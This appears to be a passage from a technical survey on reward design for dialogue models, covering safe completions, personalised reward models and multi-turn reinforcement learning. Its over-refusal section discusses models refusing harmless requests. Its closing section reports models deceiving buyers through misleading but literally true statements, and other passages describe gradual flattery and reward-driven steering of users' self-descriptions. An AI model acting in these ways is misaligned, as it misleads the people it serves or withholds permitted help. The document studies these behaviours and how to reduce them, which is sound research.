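Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. Suppose someone asks a chemistry question whose answer has both legitimate and dangerous uses. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the hazards without working instructions might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted would earn a high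 reward in this case.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score doesn't enforce them. A very helpful reply with a mild violation, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would beat a safe explanation whose scores multiply to less than 0.7. How strict the training is depends on how fast the safety score drops as a reply becomes more dangerous.

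OpenAI compared two models similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, and by a small amount for benign and ambiguous ones. Safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same elsewhere, except for a slight drop on malicious requests about illegal activity.

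Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Most of the measured benefit, then, comes from better replies to people who should not get what they asked for, rather than from fewer mistaken refusals.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI ran all of these evaluations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to add them without changing which requests the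 model refuses.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Dai and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness inherently conflicting objectives. Kim and Kumar argue that models over-refuse because they fail to work out what an ambiguous request means, and that better training could fix this.

Refusing fewer harmless messages means letting through more harmful ones, unless training makes the model better at telling the two apart. Suppose a language model in effect gives every message a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold that refuses 5% of harmless messages lets through 36% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to refuse only 2% of harmless messages lets through 52% of harmful ones. If better training raises the harmful mean to 3, a threshold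 that refuses 2% of harmless messages lets through only 17% of harmful ones, so both error rates are lower than they were at the start.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe answers across their 21 models. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because some of those models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which could hide a trade-off within each model. WaltzRL is better evidence because it reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers in the same starting model. In its filter comparison, however, blocking more replies made the model safer but less helpful.

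Kim and Kumar studied how four open models reason before answering 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely explored the harmful reading of a prompt, and when it did, the answers tended to become less safe. They conclude that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. Their own model, SEAR, gets one reward for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning, up to a cap, and a separate reward for a safe final answer. They report that it balances safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. Because the prompts in their first test were plainly harmful, that test doesn't directly show why models refuse harmless ones.

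Crude rewards and data probably explain most refusals of questions like the one about stealing a heart, since current models have largely stopped making that mistake. The biology prompts are harder because real expertise is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. If a pharmacist and a poisoner send the same question, a model that sees only the question has to treat them alike. A partial answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the details the pharmacist needs may be the ones that would help the poisoner. To do better, the model would need to know something about who is asking.

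## Reward models that differ from user to user

A reward model trained on many people's pooled choices gives a reply the same score whoever is asking. Li and colleagues prove that when many people have compared the same two replies to the same message, the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that each reply will win with a probability equal to the share of people who preferred it.

Suppose 70% of users always prefer reply A and 30% always prefer reply B. The fitted model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ in A's favour. The model applies this gap to everyone, including the 30% who prefer B. Its predicted probability is off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority. If the majority grew to 90%, the error for the minority would grow to 0.9.

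Li and colleagues call this majority voting, but the reward model only captures how preferences are split. Reinforcement learning then determines how strongly the trained model favours the majority. Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $\tau=1$ the trained model writes A 70% of the time, so a random user gets their preferred reply 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). With $\tau=0.1$ it writes A about 4,800 times as often as B, so it almost always satisfies the majority and almost never the minority. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a population split 51 to 49. A model that could tell the two groups apart could satisfy both.

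Pooling users' choices also loses how much each user has at stake. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work showing that a majority's weak preference can override a severe disadvantage to a minority. If 70% of users find a strict fasting plan slightly more useful than a gentle one, but the strict plan could put the other 30% in hospital, the fitted gap is still 0.85.

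Personalised reward models keep the Bradley–Terry formula but use a user-dependent reward $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is a user representation, meaning whatever information the system holds about that person. The methods below differ mainly in what this representation is and how they obtain it for a new user.

### A learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF (personalised RLHF), stores a short list of vectors for each user and learns them together with the language model. The representation has two parts:

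$$e_u=\big[\;e_0+o_u\;;\;e_{\text{text}}\;\big]$$

Here $e_0$ is shared by all users, $o_u$ is user $u$'s personal offset, and $e_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of any text the user has written about themselves, which can be empty. The language model receives $e_u$ as if it were a few extra tokens at the start of the conversation. When there are many users and little data from each, P-RLHF can instead build each user's vectors as a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 shared ones, which pools data from users with similar tastes.

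P-RLHF trains the policy with a personalised form of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(u)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(0)$$

Both terms apply the ordinary DPO loss to the same preference pairs, but the policy receives the user's own vectors in the first and only the shared $e_0$ and any text the user has written about themselves in the second. The second term prepares the model for new users, who supply no judgements and so have no learned offset. A new user who has written nothing about themselves therefore gets roughly what ordinary RLHF would have given them.

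In one test, Li and colleagues took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with invented ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The researchers count this as a success, which is mathematically correct because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. But no empty summary appeared in the training data, and no real person who likes brevity wants one. A reward fitted to the direction of someone's preferences can push the policy well past what that person wants.

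The P-RLHF study also tested six invented users who preferred, for example, concise or unfriendly replies. GPT-4 chose the preferred replies for training and judged the results. P-RLHF's replies won about 91% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and 70% against a model explicitly given the user's preference. For the user who liked unfriendly replies, P-RLHF won every comparison with ordinary DPO.

### Inferring a new user's type from a few choices

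A system can do better for strangers if it asks them to make a few choices first. Suppose 30% of users belong to the minority that prefers B. A new user makes three choices, each of which is four times as likely from a minority user as from a majority user. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by four for each choice:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 4^3\approx 27.4,\qquad P(\text{minority})=\frac{27.4}{28.4}\approx 96\%$$

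After one choice the probability is 63%, and after two it is 87%. With a lower prior, where only 1% of users belonged to the minority, the same three choices would raise the probability to just 39%. Members of a small group with an unusual vulnerability are therefore harder to recognise than members of a large group with an unusual taste, even when their answers are equally distinctive.

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) makes this kind of inference without a list of types. It assumes that a hidden vector $z$ explains how each person chooses. An encoder network takes a handful of the person's preference pairs, $D_u$, and outputs a probability distribution over $z$, written $q_\psi(z\mid D_u)$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

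$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z)-r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is high when a $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution helps to predict the person's other choices. The second term keeps that distribution close to a standard normal distribution unless the choices are good evidence for moving away from it, which limits overfitting when the person has made only two or three choices.

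Because VPL produces a distribution instead of a single guess, it can also pick informative questions. If both types of user would make a choice equally often, seeing that choice doesn't change the odds that the user is one type rather than the other. In a simulated control task, choosing the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues built their own test data for language models. In Pets, two invented users rank four kinds of animal and disagree about some of the rankings. The other data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of replies scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They invented users who each care about only one of these scores, and dropped the pairs of replies on which all the users agreed. To personalise the reward model, a new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed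 survey.

On the Pets pairs where the two users disagree, VPL predicted every choice correctly, compared with 63.3% for a pooled model. On UltraFeedback, VPL scored 74.8% against the pooled model's 49.8% with two user types, and 61.5% against 53.5% with four. The pooled model scored low because of how the researchers built the data. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a model that ignores the user must be wrong about one of them, so it can't beat 50%. VPL still did better than the pooled model when a quarter of the new user's answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information and the two models performed alike.

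VPL can also stop personalising without any visible sign. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on the UltraFeedback data, VPL's encoder often gave every user nearly the same $z$, whatever their choices. The reward model can predict many choices fairly well from the message and reply alone, and an encoder that outputs the standard bell curve for everyone incurs no penalty. Training can therefore settle on a single reward for all users. On Pets, this happened with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not with a 3-billion-parameter one.

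Their test for this failure is simple. They take a user's preference pairs, swap the winner and loser in each, and give the encoder this imaginary opposite user. In a working model the average of $z$ changes sign, while in a collapsed one it barely moves. Kim and Kim turn the test into an extra training loss. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance of $z$ for the real user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the opposite user, the loss is

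$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

It is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. Together with two changes to the networks, this reduced the collapse and improved predictions.

### A written summary of the user

Users also can't read or correct a vector. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a short text instead. In its method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), a language model called the summariser turns a user's history $c$ into a summary $z$, which the reward model takes as one of its inputs when scoring replies.

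Nobody writes model summaries for the summariser to imitate. It learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a summary is how well that summary helps to predict one of the user's choices:

$$R(z)=\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z)-r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)$$

A summary receives a reward of −0.13 if it makes the preferred reply score 2 points higher than the other reply, −0.69 if it provides no useful information and both replies score the same, and −2.13 if it makes the wrong reply score 2 points higher. Training alternates between improving the summariser for the current reward model and training the reward model on the new summaries. Because each model keeps changing the other's task, Nam and colleagues chose PPO, which handles rewards that shift during training fairly well.

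Asking a language model for a summary without training it for the task worked less well. Even GPT-4's summaries often missed details that mattered for predicting choices, and an untrained summariser tends to record what a user talked about rather than what kind of reply they like. Giving the reward model the user's whole history also did worse than a trained summary when the topic changed. In one test, the researchers trained on users who liked talking about dogs or cats and tested on users who preferred rabbits or birds.

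Nam and colleagues report that PLUS raised reward-model accuracy by 11% to 77% over a pooled model and, for new users and topics, by 25% over the best earlier personalised method. PLUS can also summarise a new user's ordinary past conversations, so the user doesn't have to compare any replies.

The summariser gets no reward for including a fact about the user unless it helps predict their choices, which limits what the summary will contain. If someone recovering from an eating disorder keeps choosing strict meal plans, "likes strict meal plans" predicts those choices well, and mentioning the disorder may not improve the prediction.

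### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind give every user the same list of reward features and let each user weigh them differently:

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each feature $\phi_k$ measures some quality of the reply, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ likes or dislikes that quality. Suppose reply A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and reply B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A user with a weight of 1 on both gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. A user who dislikes detail, with weights of −1 on detail and 1 on warmth, gives A a reward of −2 and B a reward of 1.

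A language model learns the features from many people's choices, together with each person's weights, so nobody has to name the features. For someone new, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer can find quickly.

Barreto and colleagues also work out whose choices developers should collect. Suppose $m$ people each make $n$ choices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a given model's average loss on these choices differs from its loss across the whole population by at most about

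$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

when $m$ is large. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies between one person's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much the average loss varies from person to person. More choices per person shrink only the first of these. With a fixed number of people, some error remains however many choices each of them makes.

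Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, and developers can collect 10,000 choices. Asking 10,000 people for one choice each gives a bound about 4.6 times smaller than asking 100 people for 100 each. Developers still need several choices from each person, since a single choice gives very little information about that person's weights. But the result is a good reason to distrust a personalised model trained on a few very active users.

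For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 simple properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs, and invented users who like or dislike each one, giving 8,192 possible users. They trained on some of these and tested on 500 others. After ten choices from a new user, the feature model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in the prompt, did no better than chance. Fitting personal weights to features from a pooled model didn't help, so the features need to come from training that distinguishes between users. Accuracy was good with 30 choices and rose only slightly with more.

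The invented users' preferences follow the weighted sum that the feature model assumes, which gives that model an advantage. On Poddar and colleagues' data with four types of user, the feature model scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's published 61.5%. A more realistic test used publicly available reward models as the users, since each reflects the average taste of some real group. After 50 choices from a held-out reward model, the feature model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases.

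### Learning to adapt quickly

When each person provides only a few choices, the starting weights for adaptation matter a lot. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train these starting weights using meta-learning. Their method, meta reward modelling, also uses a weighted sum of shared features, and two features were enough.

Training imitates the arrival of a new user. It takes a user's choices and sets most of them aside. Starting from the shared weights $w_0$, it takes one gradient step on the rest:

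$$w_u=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla_{w}\,\mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

It then measures the loss of $w_u$ on the choices it set aside, and changes $w_0$ and the features to reduce that loss. After many users, one small step from $w_0$ tends to reduce the loss a lot. For a real new user, the system takes the same kind of step on that person's choices.

With an ordinary average over users, the starting point could favour typical people over unusual ones. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ by $\sigma\big((\mathcal{L}_u-c)/\gamma\big)$, where $c$ is a threshold that separates hard users from easy ones, so that users whose choices the model predicts badly count for more. Weighting towards the harder half of users worked best. Concentrating on only the hardest tenth lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the hardest users either.

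### From a personal reward to a personal reply

A reward model only scores replies, so developers still need a way to change what the dialogue model writes. Using reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each user, with $r(x,y,u)$ as the reward, would cost far too much, so Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes $z$ as an input. During training, they draw $z$ at random to represent an imaginary user and reward the policy according to that user's tastes. In use, the encoder infers $z$ from the real user's choices and passes it to the policy.

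The scale of these rewards can differ between users because of how training fit them, which causes a problem. The reward gap between two replies might be 0.5 for one value of $z$ and 5 for another. With $\tau=1$, the policy would multiply the odds of the better reply by 1.6 for the first user and by 148 for the second. Poddar and colleagues fix this by replacing the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the reply to others in the data. This number always lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the rewards on a common scale. They trained these policies only in simulations, such as steering through a maze or putting a bowl where its owner likes it. With language models, they tested only the reward model.

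Developers can also use best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The dialogue model generates several replies, and the user sees the one that their reward model scores highest. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 replies from two Gemma 2 models. The personalised choice beat the pooled model's choice more often as the number of replies grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain something that suits an unusual taste. The drawback is the extra computation needed to generate as many as 40 replies and show only one.

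PLUS can also personalise an existing model without retraining it, by putting a summary of the user into the prompt. This works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. GPT-4o's replies with these summaries won 72% of comparisons with its default replies.

### How much is left with real people

The best public test of these methods is PRISM, the dataset that supplied the earlier example about South Africa's president. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked to about 20 language models. Each person had up to six conversations, some about anything they liked and others about values or a controversial subject. They said which replies they preferred, and described themselves and what they wanted from a model.

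Li and colleagues used PRISM to compare P-RLHF with ordinary DPO that also received each user's description of themselves. GPT-4o role-played each user and judged the replies. P-RLHF's replies won between 62% and 66% of the time, depending on the version, but ties counted as wins for both sides and the test had only 76 samples from 20 people. Half of those people were new to the model, so it had no learned vectors for them. A version without the self-descriptions won 51% of the time with the same 20 people, and 65% on 256 replies with 70 people. The true benefit could therefore be much smaller or larger than the main result.

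Cai and colleagues ran a larger comparison on two sets of real choices. From PRISM they kept the 1,287 people with enough conversations. The other set contained 40 people who had each compared thousands of summaries of Reddit posts. In each set, they left half the people out of training and treated them as new users. Each new PRISM user supplied their choices from about three conversations, and each new Reddit user supplied 50 choices. The table shows the percentage of new users' other choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits. The results for meta reward modelling use the same underlying pretrained model as VPL and LoRe.

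| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, the same for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| LoRe (shared features, personal weights) | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe (written description of the user) | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9 | 69.0 |

These differences are tiny. VPL beat the pooled model by 25 points with two invented types of user, but did no better than it with real people. Meta reward modelling came out ahead on both datasets, by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. Built on a newer pretrained model, it reached 65.2% and 69.6%, but some of that gain comes from the better starting model. Without the meta-learning, it scored 63.1% on PRISM, which is worse than a model that ignores the user. PLUS does not appear in this comparison, and the closest method that does is SynthesizeMe, which writes its descriptions by reasoning about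 a user's past choices instead of learning which descriptions predict new ones.

Part of the gap between invented and real users comes from the test data. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their invented users agreed. Real data contains many such pairs, because most people prefer a reply that answers the question. Real people also contradict themselves, and their tastes don't reduce to one of four scores. For everyday requests, a pooled reward model may already capture most of what can be predicted from a few of a user's choices. Personalisation could still matter a great deal on the few messages where people truly disagree, but an average over all pairs would hardly show it.

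Average accuracy can also hide people whom the model serves badly. For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, meta reward modelling was right only 37.9% of the time, and the other methods did worse. Cai and colleagues take this to mean that existing methods struggle with people whose preferences are unusual. But selecting the worst tenth after the test also picks out people who scored low by chance. If a model were right 65% of the time for every person, and each person were tested on ten pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. To find out whether some people are harder to predict, researchers would need to identify the low scorers on one set of choices and test them again on another.

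### Accuracy is not a measure of harm

The accuracies and win rates in all this work measure whether a model predicts or produces what a user likes, not whether it causes harm. Poddar and colleagues suggest one way VPL might improve safety, though they did not test it. If its distribution over $z$ stays wide, it is unclear what kind of person the user is, and the system could stop or decline to answer.

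A more accurate personalised reward model can be less safe. One of the two invented user types in the UltraFeedback data cares about helpfulness but not honesty. To count as correct for this user, a reward model has to score the more helpful reply higher even when it is less honest. P-RLHF's perfect record with the user who liked unfriendly replies raises the same concern. Li and colleagues illustrate their PRISM results with a conversation about drinking alcohol between the model and a user who wanted it to behave like a human friend. They judge only the personalised reply appropriate, because in it the model acts as a good listener. Such a reply could be exactly right or badly wrong for someone with a drinking problem, and the user's preferences are not enough to tell which.

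Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety. The weight on such a feature would have to stay fixed. If the system fitted it to each user's choices like the other weights, someone who kept choosing dangerous replies would end up with a negative weight on safety. A safer design would subtract a cost that the user's choices can't change:

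$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)$$

A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF could supply $C$. This would stop personalisation from making the model give weapon instructions to users who prefer such replies. It would not protect someone for whom an ordinary fasting plan is dangerous, because $C(x,y)$ is the same for everyone. To protect that person, the cost would also have to depend on the user, and developers would need to learn it from something other than which replies that user prefers.

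## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations with simulated users

A dialogue model could often find out whether a strict fasting plan is dangerous for a user by asking, but training on single replies does little to reward asking. Suppose 5% of the people who request such a plan are recovering from an eating disorder. Giving the plan immediately has a value of −40 for these users and 1 for everyone else, so the average value is 0.95 − 2, or −1.05. Asking about the user's health first causes a short delay, which reduces the value by 0.1. If everyone answers honestly, the model can then give the plan to the 95% and a gentler answer, worth 0.5, to the rest, for an average of about 0.88.

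A rater who compares the two opening replies sees a complete plan and a question with no advice, and will often prefer the plan. The question is valuable because of the user's answer, but the user hasn't answered yet when the rater scores the reply. Even if a careful rater guesses what the user would say, the reward then depends on that guess rather than on what the user says.

Slow harms cause the opposite problem, because each reply looks better than it is. Suppose each reply raises a user's confidence in a false idea by two percentage points. Few raters would call any one of those replies harmful, but twenty of them raise the user's confidence from 50% to 90%. A reward model given the whole conversation might penalise the twentieth reply, but the user already believes the idea by then. If the training conversations are recordings, the user's next message is the same whatever the model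 writes, so the model is never trained on the effects of its own flattery.

### Scoring a conversation and dividing the credit

Instead of rewarding single replies, developers can let the model hold a full conversation, score it, and work out which replies deserve the credit.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, set this up as a Markov decision process, the usual model of a task with many steps. The state $s_t$ is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, and the user's next message produces the new state. If $R_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, training maximises

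$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R_t\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.9$, a score of 1 at the end of a ten-turn conversation is worth about 0.39 to the first reply.

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show how much each of the ten replies contributed to it. PPO usually handles this with a second network, the critic, which predicts the remaining reward from any point in the conversation. If the critic predicts 0.4 before the model asks a question and 0.7 after the user answers, the question gets a credit of about 0.3 (ignoring the discount). Training can therefore make the model more likely to ask a question even if the question itself provides no advice.

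Each update needs many new conversations, and collecting them from real users would mean having those users talk to a half-trained model. Researchers therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the human side. Of the three training methods below, only the one against deception targets harm. The curiosity reward and RLPA target personalisation, although a model that learns to ask about its user could also use the answers to avoid harming that user.

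### Paying the model to learn about its user

The per-user reward models in the previous section mostly need a user's past choices or other history. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to learn about a new user during the conversation. It keeps the usual end-of-conversation reward and adds a reward at each turn for improving the estimate of who the user is.

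Let $b_t$ be the estimate after $t$ turns, a list of probabilities for the possible types of user. Let $\Phi(b_t)$, called the potential, measure how good the estimate is. One choice is the probability it gives to the user's true type, which the trainers know because they created the simulated user. As a potential-based reward, the payment for a turn is

$$r^{\text{curiosity}}_t=\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t)$$

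With $\gamma=1$, the model immediately receives a reward of 0.35 for a question whose answer raises the probability of the true type from 25% to 60%. Without this reward, it would have to learn the question's value from whether its advice turned out well several turns later.

Extra rewards can easily change what a model is trying to do. A fixed bonus for every question, for example, would produce a model that never stops asking. Potential-based rewards should avoid this because nearly everything cancels when they are added up over a conversation:

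$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(b_T)-\Phi(b_0)$$

If the potential is set to zero when the conversation ends, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(b_0)$. This total is the same for every policy because $b_0$ is the estimate before anyone has spoken. The policy that was best without the extra reward is therefore still best with it. The extra reward only gives the model earlier feedback on which turns were useful.

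The guarantee depends on setting the final potential to zero. Otherwise, the model also earns $\gamma^T\Phi(b_T)$ for what it knows at the end, and it may keep asking questions that don't help the user. In that case, the choice of potential also matters. $\Phi$ could measure how certain the estimate is instead of how accurate it is, which has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know the user's true type. But a tutor could then earn the reward by telling a student that they learn best from stories until the student agrees. The estimate would become very certain because the model had changed the student's account of themselves, not because it had learned about them. This would itself harm someone who is already losing track of what they believe.

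One test was a new task called Exercise Recommendation, in which the model plays a health adviser. It asks the simulated user questions over several turns, then recommends a fitness strategy. It earns the final reward only if this matches the strategy assigned to that user's profile. The model recommended the right strategy 54% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 68.5% after ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning. Adding the curiosity reward raised the rate further. The other test, Education Dialogue, simulates a teacher and a student.

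This task resembles the fasting example because the right advice depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned. But the training penalises a wrong recommendation equally whether it is merely unsuitable or would injure the user. The training therefore gives the model no reason to ask about a rare heart condition before asking about a common preference for swimming.

### RLPA: separate rewards for the profile and the reply

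In Zhao and colleagues' method, RLPA (reinforcement learning for personalised alignment), the model produces a reply and an inferred profile of the user at each turn. The profile gives values for attributes such as preferences, personality traits and goals. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, with a true profile in its prompt and an instruction to reveal it gradually.

The profile reward compares the inferred profile $\hat{\mathcal P}_t$ with the true one $\mathcal P$:

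$$R_t^{\text{profile}}=\frac{2\,|\hat{\mathcal P}_t\cap\mathcal P|}{|\hat{\mathcal P}_t|+|\mathcal P|}$$

If the true profile has ten entries and the model lists six, four of them correctly, the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. Missing entries and wrong guesses both lower the reward.

GPT-4o-mini also judges each reply to produce the response reward. It checks whether the reply fits the inferred profile, for example in style and the goals it serves. The reply must also pass five yes-or-no tests for naturalness, relevance, logical consistency, engagement and informativeness. The test results are multiplied together, so failing any test gives a reward of zero. None of the tests is about harm, and rewarding engagement could work against a user who is becoming dependent on the model.

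Because the judge scores replies against the inferred profile, not the true one, a reply that suits a mistaken profile can still earn the full response reward, and only the profile reward corrects the mistake. But separate rewards make failures easier to diagnose, since developers can see whether the model inferred the wrong profile or replied badly despite inferring the right one.

RLPA also differs from the curiosity reward by rewarding the accuracy of the profile at every turn rather than its improvement. A fact learned on the second turn of ten is therefore rewarded nine times, which encourages the model to learn early. But these rewards don't cancel out over the conversation, so they can change which policy is best. If the model can affect how long a conversation lasts, they also reward it for continuing.

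Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations with user profiles. The table gives average alignment scores, and higher scores mean that replies fitted the user better. The second column of scores is for users whose profiles contain kinds of attributes absent from training.

| Model and method | Familiar attributes | New attributes |
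|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 7.97 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, self-critic prompt | 52.43 | 7.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 44.32 | 24.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, DPO | 45.27 | 27.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, RLPA | 73.38 | 52.74 |
| GPT-4o, self-critic prompt | 74.59 | 54.66 |

The gain over DPO is large in both columns, and a very small model scores close to the much larger GPT-4o. Training on live conversations with a simulated user therefore seems to have benefits that training on fixed examples doesn't. But GPT-4o-mini both played the user and judged the replies throughout training, so some of the gain may come from learning which replies GPT-4o-mini rates as personal.

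### Penalising false beliefs over a whole conversation

A seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop assistant whose customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen. The laptop doesn't have one, but the assistant praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" and the customer concludes that it does. Judges that check each statement separately for deception find none in this conversation.

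Their measure, belief misalignment, looks at the listener instead. Let $\phi$ be a list of facts, each coded as 1 (true) or 0 (false), and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the listener's beliefs about them before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ messages. Then

$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\|\phi-b_n\|_1-\|\phi-b_0\|_1\Big)$$

The double bars denote the sum of the differences between beliefs and facts, so with yes-or-no beliefs they count the facts the listener has wrong. If a buyer is wrong about one fact at the start and three after four messages, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the listener ended up better informed. As with the curiosity reward, the measure is a sum of turn-to-turn changes in which the middle terms cancel. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

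Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with four other measures on 60 conversations that 20 people had rated for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the ratings (0.79). The correlation was 0.67 for the share of messages that a judge model labelled deceptive.

The conversations came from four tasks, with language models on both sides. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advises a tired patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. Ordinary instruction tuning, which often includes RLHF, reduced misalignment in some tasks and increased it in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lowered the misalignment score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task. In the house task, where misleading the buyer helps the seller, it raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from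 0.20 to 0.67. Telling the 70B model to be truthful didn't help. In the tests of different prompts, its score was slightly higher with the instruction (0.75) than without it (0.68).

The researchers used reinforcement learning only on the house task. They started from the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning and trained it on about 9,700 dialogue pairs, with a reward that included belief misalignment. The table shows results on separate test conversations. Task reward measures how well the seller did.

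| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO achieved a reduction of 77.6% compared with the Instruct model, but the reduction is 74% compared with the model they actually trained. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved more than half of this reduction without lowering the task reward. PPO cut the task reward by about a quarter, which the paper describes as no significant sacrifice. Some loss is to be expected, since an honest seller will persuade fewer buyers to visit a house that doesn't suit them.

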